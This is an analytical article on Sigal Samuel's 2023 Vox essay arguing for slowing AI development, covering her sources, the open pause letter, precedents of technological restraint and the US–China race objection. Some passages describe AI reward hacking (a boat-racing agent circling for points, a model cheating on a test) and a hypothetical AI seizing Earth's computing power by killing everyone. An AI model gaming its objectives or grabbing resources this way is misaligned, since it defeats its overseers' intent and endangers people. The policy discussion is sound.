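# Sigal Samuel's Vox essay "The case for slowing down AI" (2023)

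## The essay, its sources and its reception in 2023

Sigal Samuel's *The case for slowing down AI* (2023) is an essay from Future Perfect, a section of the American news site Vox. Samuel, a senior reporter there, argues that people can and should deliberately slow the development of artificial intelligence. Most of the essay answers three objections: that technological progress is inevitable, that the United States would lose a race with China, and that researchers must build advanced AI before they can learn to make it safe. Samuel closes by proposing that AI improve gradually over a couple of decades, rather than leap ahead now or after a pause of several years.

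Companies were releasing new AI systems quickly when Samuel wrote. In 2022 the public got DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which turn a few words into a picture, and then OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot that unsettled some of its first users. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that could take in images as well as text. Google and the Chinese company Baidu rushed to release rivals because they feared falling behind. Samuel opens the essay with a scene from that February, when a Microsoft executive told reporters in Washington that “computers need to be accountable to machines”, then corrected the last word to “people”.

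The essay was almost certainly published on 20 March 2023, though sources give different dates. Daily-Dose's *20 March, 2023* (2023), a daily digest of news feeds, lists it among Vox's items for that Monday, with the next piece in the same series still “coming Tuesday”. A notice in the art and technology magazine HOLO, *Safety First! Sigal Samuel Argues for Slowing Down the AI Arms Race* (2023), has the same date. Upcarta, an index of online articles, gives 13 March, which cannot be right for the essay as it stands, since Samuel mentions GPT-4 and links to an article about it from 14 March. Upcarta's summary mentions ChatGPT and Bing but not GPT-4, so the earlier date may come from a draft.

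The essay appeared in Vox's *Against doomerism* (2023), a series of articles against the belief that humanity has no future. Although the essay is about machines that might kill everyone, it fits the series because Samuel claims early on that people can still prevent this disaster, since nobody has yet built catastrophic AI. She contrasts this with the nuclear bomb, which nobody can uninvent.

### Samuel's reasons for wanting a slowdown

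In a slowdown, companies, governments or researchers deliberately reduce the rate at which AI systems become more capable. A pause is a complete stop, for a fixed or indefinite period, to some class of AI work, such as training the largest models. Samuel calls for a slowdown, which someone can support while thinking a pause useless or harmful. A proposal can also combine the two. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, described to Samuel a drastic slowdown made up of repeated pauses. In her ideal world, developers would stop making AI more powerful for five to ten years while society got used to the existing systems and researchers studied them until they had little left to learn. Developers would then take one small step up and wait another five to ten years.

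Samuel's main reason for slowing down AI is the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people want and not merely what they literally specified. She illustrates it with a very intelligent system that is told to calculate the number of atoms in the universe. The system works out that it could do the job better with all the computing power on Earth, so it releases an engineered virus that kills everyone and leaves the infrastructure intact. The system needs no malice to do this, but it must be able to plan and act at that level, and it must put the count above everything else. Samuel offers no argument that real systems will be like this, so the example explains what misalignment means but isn't evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

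Samuel bases her estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe on a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI. Nearly half of the respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome that was “extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)”. The figure is accurate, but it is the most alarming one available. The median answer was 5 percent, a quarter of the respondents answered zero, and only about one in six of the researchers contacted replied. The group ran a larger survey in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents, and got similar results. Between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. The surveys show that serious worry is common in the field, but they don't measure the risk well, because researchers who build AI systems have no special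 training in forecasting and the event has no precedent.

The essay's best evidence is a public list of more than 60 cases in which AI systems did something other than what their designers wanted. Samuel links to the list, which the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna maintains. In a typical entry, a system gets a high score in a video game by exploiting the scoring instead of playing well. In one well-known case, a system in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles hitting the same few targets because that earned more points than finishing the race. Such cases support the part of the atom story in which a machine satisfies the letter of its instructions, but they have no bearing on the part in which it takes resources from the people in its way.

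Samuel also wants to reach readers who find talk of extinction far-fetched, so she gives the example of Amazon's hiring algorithm. Amazon built it to pick out promising job applicants, but it favoured people who resembled those the company had preferred in the past. It marked down words associated with women, such as the name of a women's college, and ended up rejecting women. The program did what its designers had programmed it to do, but Amazon presumably wanted it to find the best applicants. Samuel calls harms of this kind the alignment problem “writ small”. In her view, anyone who worries about biased software already has enough reason to want AI development to slow down until there is more technical knowledge and more regulation.

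The diagnosis seems fair, but the conclusion follows less easily. Amazon's engineers began work on their hiring tool in 2014, using methods that were crude compared with ChatGPT, so a limit on the most advanced models would not have stopped them. A rule requiring employers to test hiring software for bias might have stopped them. The present harms therefore support regulation, which Samuel also wants, better than they support slowing progress on the most advanced models.

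Samuel gives little space to the benefits of AI. She raises drug discovery and climate modelling as possible reasons to move quickly, and replies that many experts think the risks are too large. She does not try to weigh the benefits against the risks.

### Katja Grace's post and Samuel's interviews

Much of the argument comes from *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a long post that Katja Grace published on 22 December 2022, three months before Samuel's essay. Grace was the lead researcher at AI Impacts and had also helped run the 2022 survey. Grace (2022) complained of a double standard among people who fear that AI will cause human extinction. She thought they would take on almost any technical problem to make AI safe, yet they dismissed the idea of slowing AI down as hopelessly ambitious, mostly without thinking about it.

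Samuel's most memorable line, that we could just not build the doom machine, echoes the subtitle of Grace's post, “Averting doom by not building the doom machine”. The post also contains versions of Samuel's remark that the topic is practically taboo, the list of technologies that societies have held back, the suggestion that journals verify results without printing the details, the story of the physicist Leo Szilard keeping nuclear research from Nazi Germany, and the simple game-theoretic reasoning about China. Samuel credits Grace by name for most of this and links to the post.

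Samuel also narrowed Grace's argument. Grace counted three things as slowing down dangerous AI: reducing the speed of progress in general, moving effort from riskier work to safer work, and halting whole categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. A pause falls under the last of these. Grace also gathered about ten objections, three of them from the blogger Scott Alexander, and Samuel's essay deals with only a few. It omits the worries that calls for a slowdown would alienate safety researchers' friends inside the AI companies and that regulators understand too little about advanced AI to regulate it well. More seriously, it omits the objection that advanced AI might help so much with other threats to human survival that it lowers the total risk, in which case a slowdown could make humanity less safe.

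Samuel's essay also expresses less doubt than Grace's blog post. Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research. She argued that a sensible first guess is “probably”, and that the idea deserved a decent amount of thought before anyone dismissed it. Samuel finds “good reason to think that would be a very good idea”.

Samuel's contribution was reporting. Her closing proposal draws on Cotra's idea that people should ask how suddenly transformative AI will arrive, not only when. Transformative AI here means AI that can automate all the human work needed to drastically speed up science, technology and the economy. Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, questioned whether AI is something one country can win. Toner was also on OpenAI's board at the time, which Samuel doesn't mention. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist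 at George Washington University whom Samuel places at Georgetown, said that China might develop AI more slowly than the United States.

At the February meeting in Washington, Samuel also asked a Microsoft executive, whom she does not name, whether the United States should slow down. He said it could not risk doing so. Apart from a refrain that Samuel attributes to Silicon Valley technologists in general, his answer is the only statement in favour of speed from her interviews, so readers get the objections to slowing down mostly in the words of people who reject them.

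### The open letter and its opponents

On Wednesday 29 March, nine days after the essay came out, the Future of Life Institute released an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Slowing down AI was now in the headlines, and readers soon linked the essay with the letter. Samuel was not replying to the letter, which is dated 22 March, after her essay was published.

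The letter's signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They complained, as quoted in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, that developers were “locked in an out-of-control race” to build minds that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk.

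No leading lab stopped for six months, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter did affect public discussion, and Platformer called it a milestone in bringing fear of AI to a mainstream audience. But that effect faded, and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* recalls that people went on to use AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and stopped talking about the end of the world.

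Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI, thought a six-month pause was far too short. “We need to shut it all down,” he wrote in Time magazine on 29 March. Samuel's position is very different, because she wants AI to go on improving.

Opponents of the letter thought it asked for too much. On the day of its release, Jim Samuel (not Sigal Samuel) posted a preprint, *Response to the March 2023 'Pause Giant AI Experiments'* (2023), in which he said he was surprised that such intelligent people had signed a call for a pause because of ambiguous risks and unproven dangers. Bailey (2023) made a fuller case that summer in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason. He starts with the poor record of people who predict the end of the world. In 1963, for instance, the philosopher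 Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century. Bailey then objects to the letter's condition that labs develop powerful AI only when they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. He argues that meeting this condition would require nearly perfect foresight, which humans do not have.

Neither point weakens Samuel's essay much. The record of failed prophecy is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of doom, but Samuel makes no such forecast and calls extinction “speculative”. The demand for foresight is a weakness in the letter's wording, but gradual progress requires less foresight because people can find and correct mistakes before the next step. Poor foresight is also a weak argument for going fast, because it undermines optimistic predictions as much as predictions of disaster.

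### Readers, and Samuel's later writing

The essay attracted modest attention. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, recommended it on Twitter the day it came out as an "excellent piece" that dealt with the common arguments of "pro-AI industry propagandists". CSET, Toner's centre at Georgetown, posted a short notice summarising her point that a race is the wrong picture of AI. A list of public requests for an AI slowdown that circulated in April 2023 included the essay. EA Anywhere, an online group in the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), set the essay as reading for beginners. The group's announcement, *EA Anywhere Discussion*, combines the open letter and the essay's objections in a single introduction, which may be why some readers came to think of them as one campaign.

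A user named oldschool posted the whole text on a computer-security forum, where one reply agreed that slowing technology down is futile and that researchers might as well keep building, and dismissed the talk of an arms race with China. No published rebuttal of the essay seems to exist, and most of its opponents in 2023 were opponents of the letter. Scholarly citations, if there are any, are hard to find.

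Samuel returned to the subject in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI smarter than all of humanity would kill everyone, and that the only reasonable course is to stop all efforts to build one, if necessary by bombing data centres. Yudkowsky has put the chance of extinction at 99.5 percent, and Soares told Samuel his estimate was above 95 percent. Samuel's essay on the book ran in Vox as *“AI will kill everyone” is not an argument. It's a worldview*, and elsewhere as *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*.

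In it she describes reading the book alongside the work of people who regard AI as a normal technology, a big change like electricity that society can adapt to with safety research and sensible rules. Each side convinced her while she was reading it, which reminded her of the drawing that looks like a rabbit one moment and a duck the next. Samuel, who trained in philosophy, usually finds it easy to compare an argument with its counterargument, but here she could not. She explains that each camp holds a whole worldview, in which assumptions, ways of reading evidence, methods of prediction and values support one another, so a faulty part is hard to see from outside. She proposes taking each story apart and examining the pieces.

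Samuel was more guarded in 2025 than in 2023. In the 2023 essay, she used the atom-counting machine to explain why AI might destroy humanity, then turned to the objections. By 2025 she found many of the arguments for doom “alarmingly compelling” but not sufficient, because they come bundled with assumptions and values that a reader may not share. She had not joined the opposing camp either, and according to the Vox newsletter *The philosophy to shrimp pipeline*, she suspected that neither camp had the best way of looking at AI. A slowdown was always a middle position between shutting AI development down and leaving it alone, so the later essay is compatible with the earlier one, though it does not repeat the call for a slowdown. Samuel was still at Future Perfect in April 2026, when her editor introduced her advice to parents on raising children for an economy that AI is changing (Courage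 2026, *How to prepare kids for AI's disruption*).

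## Can a technology be held back? The essay's precedents

Samuel first answers the objection that technological progress is inevitable, so trying to slow it is futile. The technologists she interviewed in Silicon Valley told her that if they didn't build something, someone else would, and they compared technological progress to evolution. Samuel replies that people choose what to build, although strong incentives can make the choice feel as inevitable as gravity. In AI, the incentives are prestige and money, and she cites an estimate that the market for generative AI alone could pass $100 billion by the end of the decade.

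The objection that a technology can't be held back could mean that someone will eventually build every feasible and valuable technology, or that nothing anyone does can change when it is built. Only the second claim would make a slowdown futile, and it is hard to defend. Grace returned to the subject in a 2026 post and asked whether people who hold this view think that funding, the cost of inputs and regulation have no effect on the rate of development. If they believe governments can speed up a technology, they need to explain why governments can't slow it down. A slowdown doesn't require stopping a technology for good, which is much harder.

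Samuel takes most of her precedents from Grace and lists them in a few sentences. She mostly doesn't say how each one ended, though the outcomes were very different.

### Scientists who restrained themselves

In 1934 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction, in which one nucleus releases neutrons that set off reactions in others. As Samuel writes, Szilard asked the British War Office to keep the patent secret, but according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive the War Office turned him down in October 1935, and the Admiralty took the patent the following February. In December 1938 Szilard, who had lost faith in the idea, wrote to withdraw the patent. That month chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium nuclei can split, and within weeks he had changed his mind. Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and MIRI's *New report* (2015)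 summarises her findings. The patent neither hid the idea nor brought it to the military's attention, and it is unclear which of these Szilard intended.

Szilard had more success with his colleagues. In spring 1939 he and a few other émigré physicists asked researchers to stop publishing on fission, so that Germany would not learn how to build a bomb. Leading American and British physicists agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, apparently because an American journal had printed a letter submitted before all the Americans had agreed. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, publication continued freely for about another year, apart from a few papers that their authors withheld. Joliot-Curie's paper on the neutrons that fission releases prompted several countries to start weapons programmes.

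Secrecy took hold in 1940 and covered, among other results, the finding that pure graphite slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, which makes it a cheap material for a reactor. German physicists relied on a misleading measurement of their own and abandoned graphite. According to MIRI's summary, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

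Samuel calls Szilard "partly successful" until fear of a German bomb led him to write to President Roosevelt with Albert Einstein. She has the order slightly wrong, since the voluntary agreement collapsed months before that letter and the stricter secrecy came after it. She also writes that the programme Szilard urged on Roosevelt became the Manhattan Project. The letter led to a government committee on uranium, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. The episode is mostly a failure as a precedent for restraint, because one refusal broke the agreement and Szilard, who had organised the agreement, went on to help build the bomb.

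Biologists in the 1970s did better. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the new molecule into living bacteria next, but stopped after another scientist raised concerns. A year later Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine the DNA of any two organisms. Grace (2015) recounts in *The Asilomar Conference* that a committee under Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on some of these experiments in July 1974, and that everyone kept to it. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California, ended the moratorium and drew up safety guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health made the guidelines a condition of funding. They became looser as new evidence came in, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on anyone.

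Asilomar was therefore a pause of about seven months for three types of experiment, followed by years of gradually loosening rules. It did little harm beyond delaying some promising research. It is the closest of Samuel's precedents to what she wants for AI, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The people asking for restraint were among the field's leading scientists, including future Nobel laureates, and a public funder could enforce the resulting rules. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* covers both Szilard and Asilomar. Its author found only six cases resembling AI development in which private actors restrained a technology with little government involvement. Such efforts were more likely where the field was small, the risk was easy to see, journals and eminent scientists lent support, and the government looked ready to step in.

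### The strep A rule

Samuel quotes Grace's statement that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, “in spite of 500,000 global deaths every year”. Strep A is the bacterium that causes strep throat, and infection can lead to rheumatic fever, which damages the heart.

The trouble began with a 1969 report on 21 healthy siblings of rheumatic fever patients. After the siblings received a partly purified strep vaccine, two developed rheumatic fever and a third probably did. The study had no control group, and *The Path to Group A Streptococcus Vaccines*, a paper on the World Health Organization's plans for a vaccine, notes that all three had caught strep before they fell ill. *The Streptococcus pyogenes vaccine landscape* (Walkinshaw, Wright and colleagues, 2023) reports that trials of purer vaccines in the 1970s showed up to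 89 percent protection and no serious side effects. The FDA nonetheless barred strep A organisms and their derivatives from bacterial vaccines in January 1979.

The FDA says it never meant to stop such trials. Its *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* (2005) explains that the rule applied to a group of old, poorly defined products, many of them treatments for ailments such as colds and arthritis. The expert panel behind the rule had explicitly declined to condemn purified vaccines. But developers read the rule as covering everything, and about 25 years passed without a reported trial. The agency removed the rule in June 2006. Grace's wording is understandable, since even scientists in the field describe the rule as a ban on research with human subjects, for instance in *An Experimental Group A Streptococcus Vaccine That Reduces Pharyngitis and Tonsillitis*.

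The death toll is roughly right. *The global burden of group A streptococcal diseases* (2005) put it at at least 517,000 a year. SAVAC's *FACTS AND FINDINGS*, from a consortium that promotes a vaccine, gives about 319,000 deaths from rheumatic heart disease and at least 160,000 from invasive infections. But these figures count all deaths from the disease, not just those due to the rule. Nobody knows how many deaths a vaccine would have prevented, and twenty years after the repeal there still isn't one. Morrison (2026), in *The FDA Could Clear The Path For A Strep A Vaccine*, reports that no candidate is in the large final trials before approval. Research on strep A gets about $14 million a year, compared with $1.5 billion for HIV, and most of the deaths are in poorer countries, where a vaccine would earn little.

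The case shows that a few lines of regulation in one country can stall a field for decades. But it is an awkward example for an advocate of restraint, because the restraint was largely a mistake and companies had so little money at stake that uncertainty alone put them off. AI companies have far stronger reasons to test the limits of an unclear rule.

### Cloned people, edited babies and modified crops

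Human cloning comes closest on the list to a lasting halt. Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many countries then outlawed the cloning of people, and no one has produced a verified human clone since. The restraint on germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in ways its descendants inherit, has had one notorious breach. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no race to edit embryos followed.

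Grace finds it notable that countries held back without explicit coordination, even though the technology would have made them more competitive. There was some coordination in Europe, where a 1997 convention bars changes to the genes of future generations and a 1998 protocol bars human cloning, but neither the United States nor China is a party to them. The economic temptation is also easy to overstate, because countries gave up little that they could have used soon. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and a cloned child would take as long to grow up as any other. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it by screening embryos.

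Genetically modified food was a real temptation, and only some places held back. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that it had caused undue delay. American farmers planted the crops throughout, and Europe kept importing modified soya for animal feed. Asilomar was of little help in this dispute because, as *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* points out, the thinking that came out of the conference equated safety with physical containment, and crops have to grow outdoors.

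Gene drives are genetic changes that pass to nearly all of an animal's offspring and so spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use them against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Laboratory versions existed by 2015, but no one had released one into the wild when Samuel wrote, even though parties to the UN biodiversity convention had declined to adopt a moratorium. The wait was due partly to caution, since a release might be impossible to undo, and partly to unfinished work. This is at most a delay, and nobody can yet say how much of it was due to restraint.

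### How common is restraint?

A handful of examples can't show whether restraint is common or rare. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has tried to find out by collecting cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. His list had about 160 candidates when he described it to other researchers, and he warned that many needed much more analysis. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his Verfassungsblog essay on the project, mentions the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, weapons meant to scatter radioactive dust, nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet internet. The essay also mentions the many nuclear weapons programmes that governments gave up.

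Maas argues that people underestimate how often technologies are held back. People are more likely to remember the weapons that armies built than the ones they didn't. When a government drops a project out of caution, later observers also tend to assume it would never have worked.

Observers can just as easily see restraint where there was none. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car to local culture, because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. One reader found this deeply implausible and suggested that batteries were simply too weak, noting that their energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another replied that culture and engineering can't be separated so neatly, since what buyers want affects what investors pay engineers to improve. That reply is fair as history, but the electric car is still not an example of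 restraint, because nobody held it back for being dangerous. Nor is the flying shuttle, a weaving device that took thousands of years to appear because nobody had thought of it. The 160 candidates are cases to investigate, and the number that involve a deliberate sacrifice for safety must be a good deal smaller.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, counting a case only if someone might have expected to gain substantially from a technology and held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. Jeffrey Heninger studied three candidates in detail, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from them. Geoengineering to cool the planet might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented research on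 it. Safety oversight made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. During the covid pandemic, trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought vaccines more than a month sooner, but ethical concerns delayed the trials until after several vaccines had been approved.

These sums are large enough to matter, but much of the gain would have gone to the public. No company could have captured the value of a cooler planet, for example. AI Impacts regards this as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and it expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

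The nuclear case also shows how one delay can cause further delay. The cost of a new technology usually falls by a roughly constant fraction each time the total amount built doubles. When regulation and protest cut the number of new plants after about 1970, builders had fewer chances to learn, so costs stayed high and discouraged further building. AI may not work this way, because a company can make a model more capable in its own data centres without selling it to anyone, so rules about AI products might do little to slow progress on the most advanced systems.

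### Why AI may be harder to restrain

A reader of Grace's 2026 post agreed that societies can stop or delay some technologies but doubted that AI is one of them. In the reader's view, there is no scientific consensus that AI threatens human survival, the danger has little political weight, and no incident so far would convince a newcomer. A policy that prevented superintelligence would probably have massive economic costs, and it would need fast global coordination. The reader argued that no technology on Grace's list had all of these features. The thalidomide disaster had shown what an unsafe drug can do, and anyone can understand a reactor meltdown without studying physics, but people need some theory to see why a laboratory finding that a model cheated on a test is frightening.

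The reply in the same discussion was that Grace's list has many examples of large costs and of global coordination, so the real dispute is over the lack of consensus. Predicting that restraint will fail because the arguments for it haven't yet persuaded people is close to a self-fulfilling prophecy, and public awareness of AI risk is rising quickly. As for the costs, societies have often given up future gains and sometimes even damaged an existing industry, and nobody proposes taking away the AI systems people already use.

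The reply is strongest on consensus, since opinion can change, as it did about nuclear power. It is weaker on whether a society can manage high costs and global reach at once, since the precedents show each in a separate case. None of Samuel's precedents involved rival powers giving up something this profitable at short notice. They show that restraint is possible but provide little evidence about how likely it is for AI.

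A successful campaign for restraint could still be bad if it succeeded for the wrong reasons. A reviewer of Grace's 2022 post thought most of its arguments were good, but complained that most of the popular arguments for slowing AI would also count against many harmless technologies. Fear of job losses, for example, would have been a reason to oppose much of the machinery of the past two centuries. This complaint applies to Samuel's argument from biased hiring software, but not to her argument from the alignment problem, because a machine like a tractor can't pursue a goal its makers never intended.

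### Changing the incentives

Samuel asks how to change the incentives that make AI feel inevitable, and takes several of her answers from a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. One is to give academics free or cheap computing power through national research clouds, as Canada has begun to do. Academics have less reason than companies to rush a model to market, but large AI experiments needed more than 300,000 times as much computing power as a decade earlier, which put them out of reach of most universities. However, giving more researchers more computing power could just as well speed AI up as slow it down, unless the funders reserve it for safety research.

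Samuel also suggests stigmatizing unhelpful or unhelpfully fast work, so that companies feel ashamed of it instead of proud. AI Impacts found that such norms are powerful, especially when they back up enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of its regulator might not survive the scandal. But a taboo on its own is fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. A taboo is also easier to establish in a young field than in one where thousands of people have already built careers.

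The Anthropic researchers recommend both “soft” regulation (voluntary good practice) and “hard” regulation (standards and laws based on that practice). Regulators tend towards caution because they get the blame for approving something harmful and little credit for approving something good. That caution would suit Samuel, but the rules need a clear boundary, and a data centre training an AI can look much like one updating a search engine. Another reader of Grace's 2026 post worried that lawyers and compliance officers would slow safety research at least as much as everything else.

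The last option is Grace's suggestion that journals verify and announce a result without printing the details that would help other laboratories go faster. Samuel notes that OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. The week before her essay came out, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or how it was trained, citing both competition and safety. This kind of secrecy may slow a company's rivals without slowing the company itself.

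### How governments could lose the option

All these levers are useful only if they can still be pulled later. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they came to want to. He starts from a system in which governments would forbid training runs above a set amount of computation, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the limit useless. The plan depends on the chips being hard to hide, since training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them, and on very few factories being able to make them.

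Smuggling and ordinary sales could spread the chips too widely to track. Developers could learn to train one model across many small sites. Better methods also reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year on the estimates Barnett cites. At the low end, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 after five years, for a training run of the same length. At the high end, it would take fewer than 30 after two years. Barnett considers this kind of progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make people forget a method they have learned.

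The creation of a dangerous model would be just as hard to undo. A finished model can run on a few chips, and the largest open ones, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and no developer can yet prove to a rival country that it has deleted them all. On Barnett's account, Samuel's contrast between AI and the nuclear bomb no longer holds once someone trains such a model, whether or not they release it.

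Political obstacles, such as company lobbying or a refusal to let in foreign inspectors, are easier to reverse, though dependence on AI or a war between the United States and China would be harder. Barnett recommends that governments start now by tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing ways to monitor their use, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and talking to rival governments. He admits that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, which makes his advice to act early hard to refute at any date, but most of these steps would cost far less than a halt and would be useful for other purposes. They also matter for Samuel's milder proposal, because checking that AI is advancing slowly requires largely the same monitoring as checking that it has stopped.

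## Would slowing down mean losing a race with China?

The second objection Samuel considers is that even if a country can slow AI down, the United States would be foolish to do it because China would overtake it. The Microsoft executive at the February 2023 meeting told Samuel that this was a two-horse race and that Americans should first ask whether China would slow down too. He did not believe "for a moment" that China would do so just because Americans had decided to, and he compared the contest to the Cold War competition with Russia.

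The objection is stronger when it takes into account the values of whoever wins. Samuel agrees that people have reason to worry about China becoming the dominant power through AI, given its authoritarian government and its use of facial recognition in human rights abuses. Some of Grace's friends went further, arguing that even if racing would probably end in disaster, the side with better values should still try to get there first, because so much depends on who controls AI in the few good outcomes. If they are right, an American slowdown would leave the worse government in charge and add little safety, since China would build the dangerous system anyway.

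### Is there a finish line?

A Google search for "AI arms race" found fewer than 300 results before 2016 and about 248,000 by the time Samuel wrote. Her first reply is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, so there is no single finish line. Toner told her that talk of a race implies that all that matters is who is "a nose ahead" at the end, whereas AI is a huge range of technologies with many uses. Toner finds asking who will get AI first as strange as asking who will get electricity first, and thinks it matters more who uses AI, for what, and how widely. Samuel concludes that people should care about the norms each country adopts as well as its speed.

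This is a good reply to anyone who thinks one model release will decide the contest, but it fits badly with Samuel's reasons for wanting a slowdown. She worries about AI that could automate research. Unlike electricity, such a system could help build its successor, so a lead of a few months might grow. To the extent that AI does resemble electricity, being first matters less, but extinction also seems less likely.

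The comparison also doesn't mean a slowdown has no downsides. Elliot Leavy (2026) argues against one in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the British magazine UnHerd. He says a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open model that everyone else builds on. China already leads in open models, which anyone can download and modify. Users downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open model, three billion times in six months, and many developing countries are adopting Chinese systems. Leavy expects this to give China great leverage. He adds that a rule requiring an owner who can recall a dangerous model would make open models impossible.

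Leavy's argument about open models uses Toner's own measure, widespread use. By that measure, strict rules on releasing models could put the United States at some disadvantage. The disadvantage would be smaller if the rules applied only to the most capable systems, because American companies could still give away less capable ones.

### Would China go slowly anyway?

Ding told Samuel that it might be a mistake to think of China as pushing ahead without regulation. He thought China could even develop AI more slowly than the United States, because its government is so concerned with keeping technology secure and controllable. Samuel adds that an unpredictable chatbot could be a nightmare for a party that polices political discussion.

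Ding was right about regulation. In August 2023 China brought in rules for public chatbots that require companies to keep the output in line with "core socialist values" and, in many cases, to pass a security assessment. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content. However, the 2023 rules exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, so they do little to limit how capable Chinese models become or how fast they improve.

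The prediction that China would be slower has proved less accurate. In June 2023, Toner, Ding and Jenny Xiao argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese language models were well behind American ones and that the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched a model OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier. In late 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones, but the Associated Press's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes them as powerful and often cheaper to use.

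China is much further behind in computing power. It has plenty of energy, but the Chinese company Huawei makes far fewer chips than its American rival Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips are less energy-efficient.

American companies are some months ahead and have more computing power, which gives them room to delay a model by weeks or perhaps months. The pauses of five to ten years that Cotra described would be too long unless China paused too.

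Chinese leaders share some of the fears that Ding mentioned. In September 2026 the minister of state security wrote that AI posed six main risks, including a threat to the political regime's security. But Beijing dismissed the idea of slowing down, Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. A government that wants controllable AI may tighten its control over companies instead of slowing development.

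### Grace's games

Grace used simple game theory to ask whether the rivals are in an arms race. In her first game, two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit, but one who builds alone also takes the other's 10 units. Building therefore earns a player 9 units instead of 0 if the other holds back, and limits the loss to 1 instead of 10 if the other builds. Each player does better by building whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. This is an arms race, the situation the executive had in mind.

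Grace then added the danger that AI destroys everything. If anyone builds, disaster strikes with probability *p* and both players lose their 10 units. A lone builder pays 1, gains 10 if there is no disaster and loses 10 if there is one, which comes to −1 + 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 9 − 20*p*. A player who holds back while the other builds loses 10 either way, to the rival or to the disaster. Each player's expected result is then:

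| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| **You hold back** | −10 | 0 |

Grace works through the cases where disaster is impossible, certain, or 50% likely. The thresholds between these cases are calculated here from her numbers and do not appear in her post. If the other side holds back, building is the better choice when 9 − 20*p* is more than 0, that is, when *p* is below 0.45. If the other side builds, building is the better choice when −1 − 10*p* is more than −10, that is, when *p* is below 0.9.

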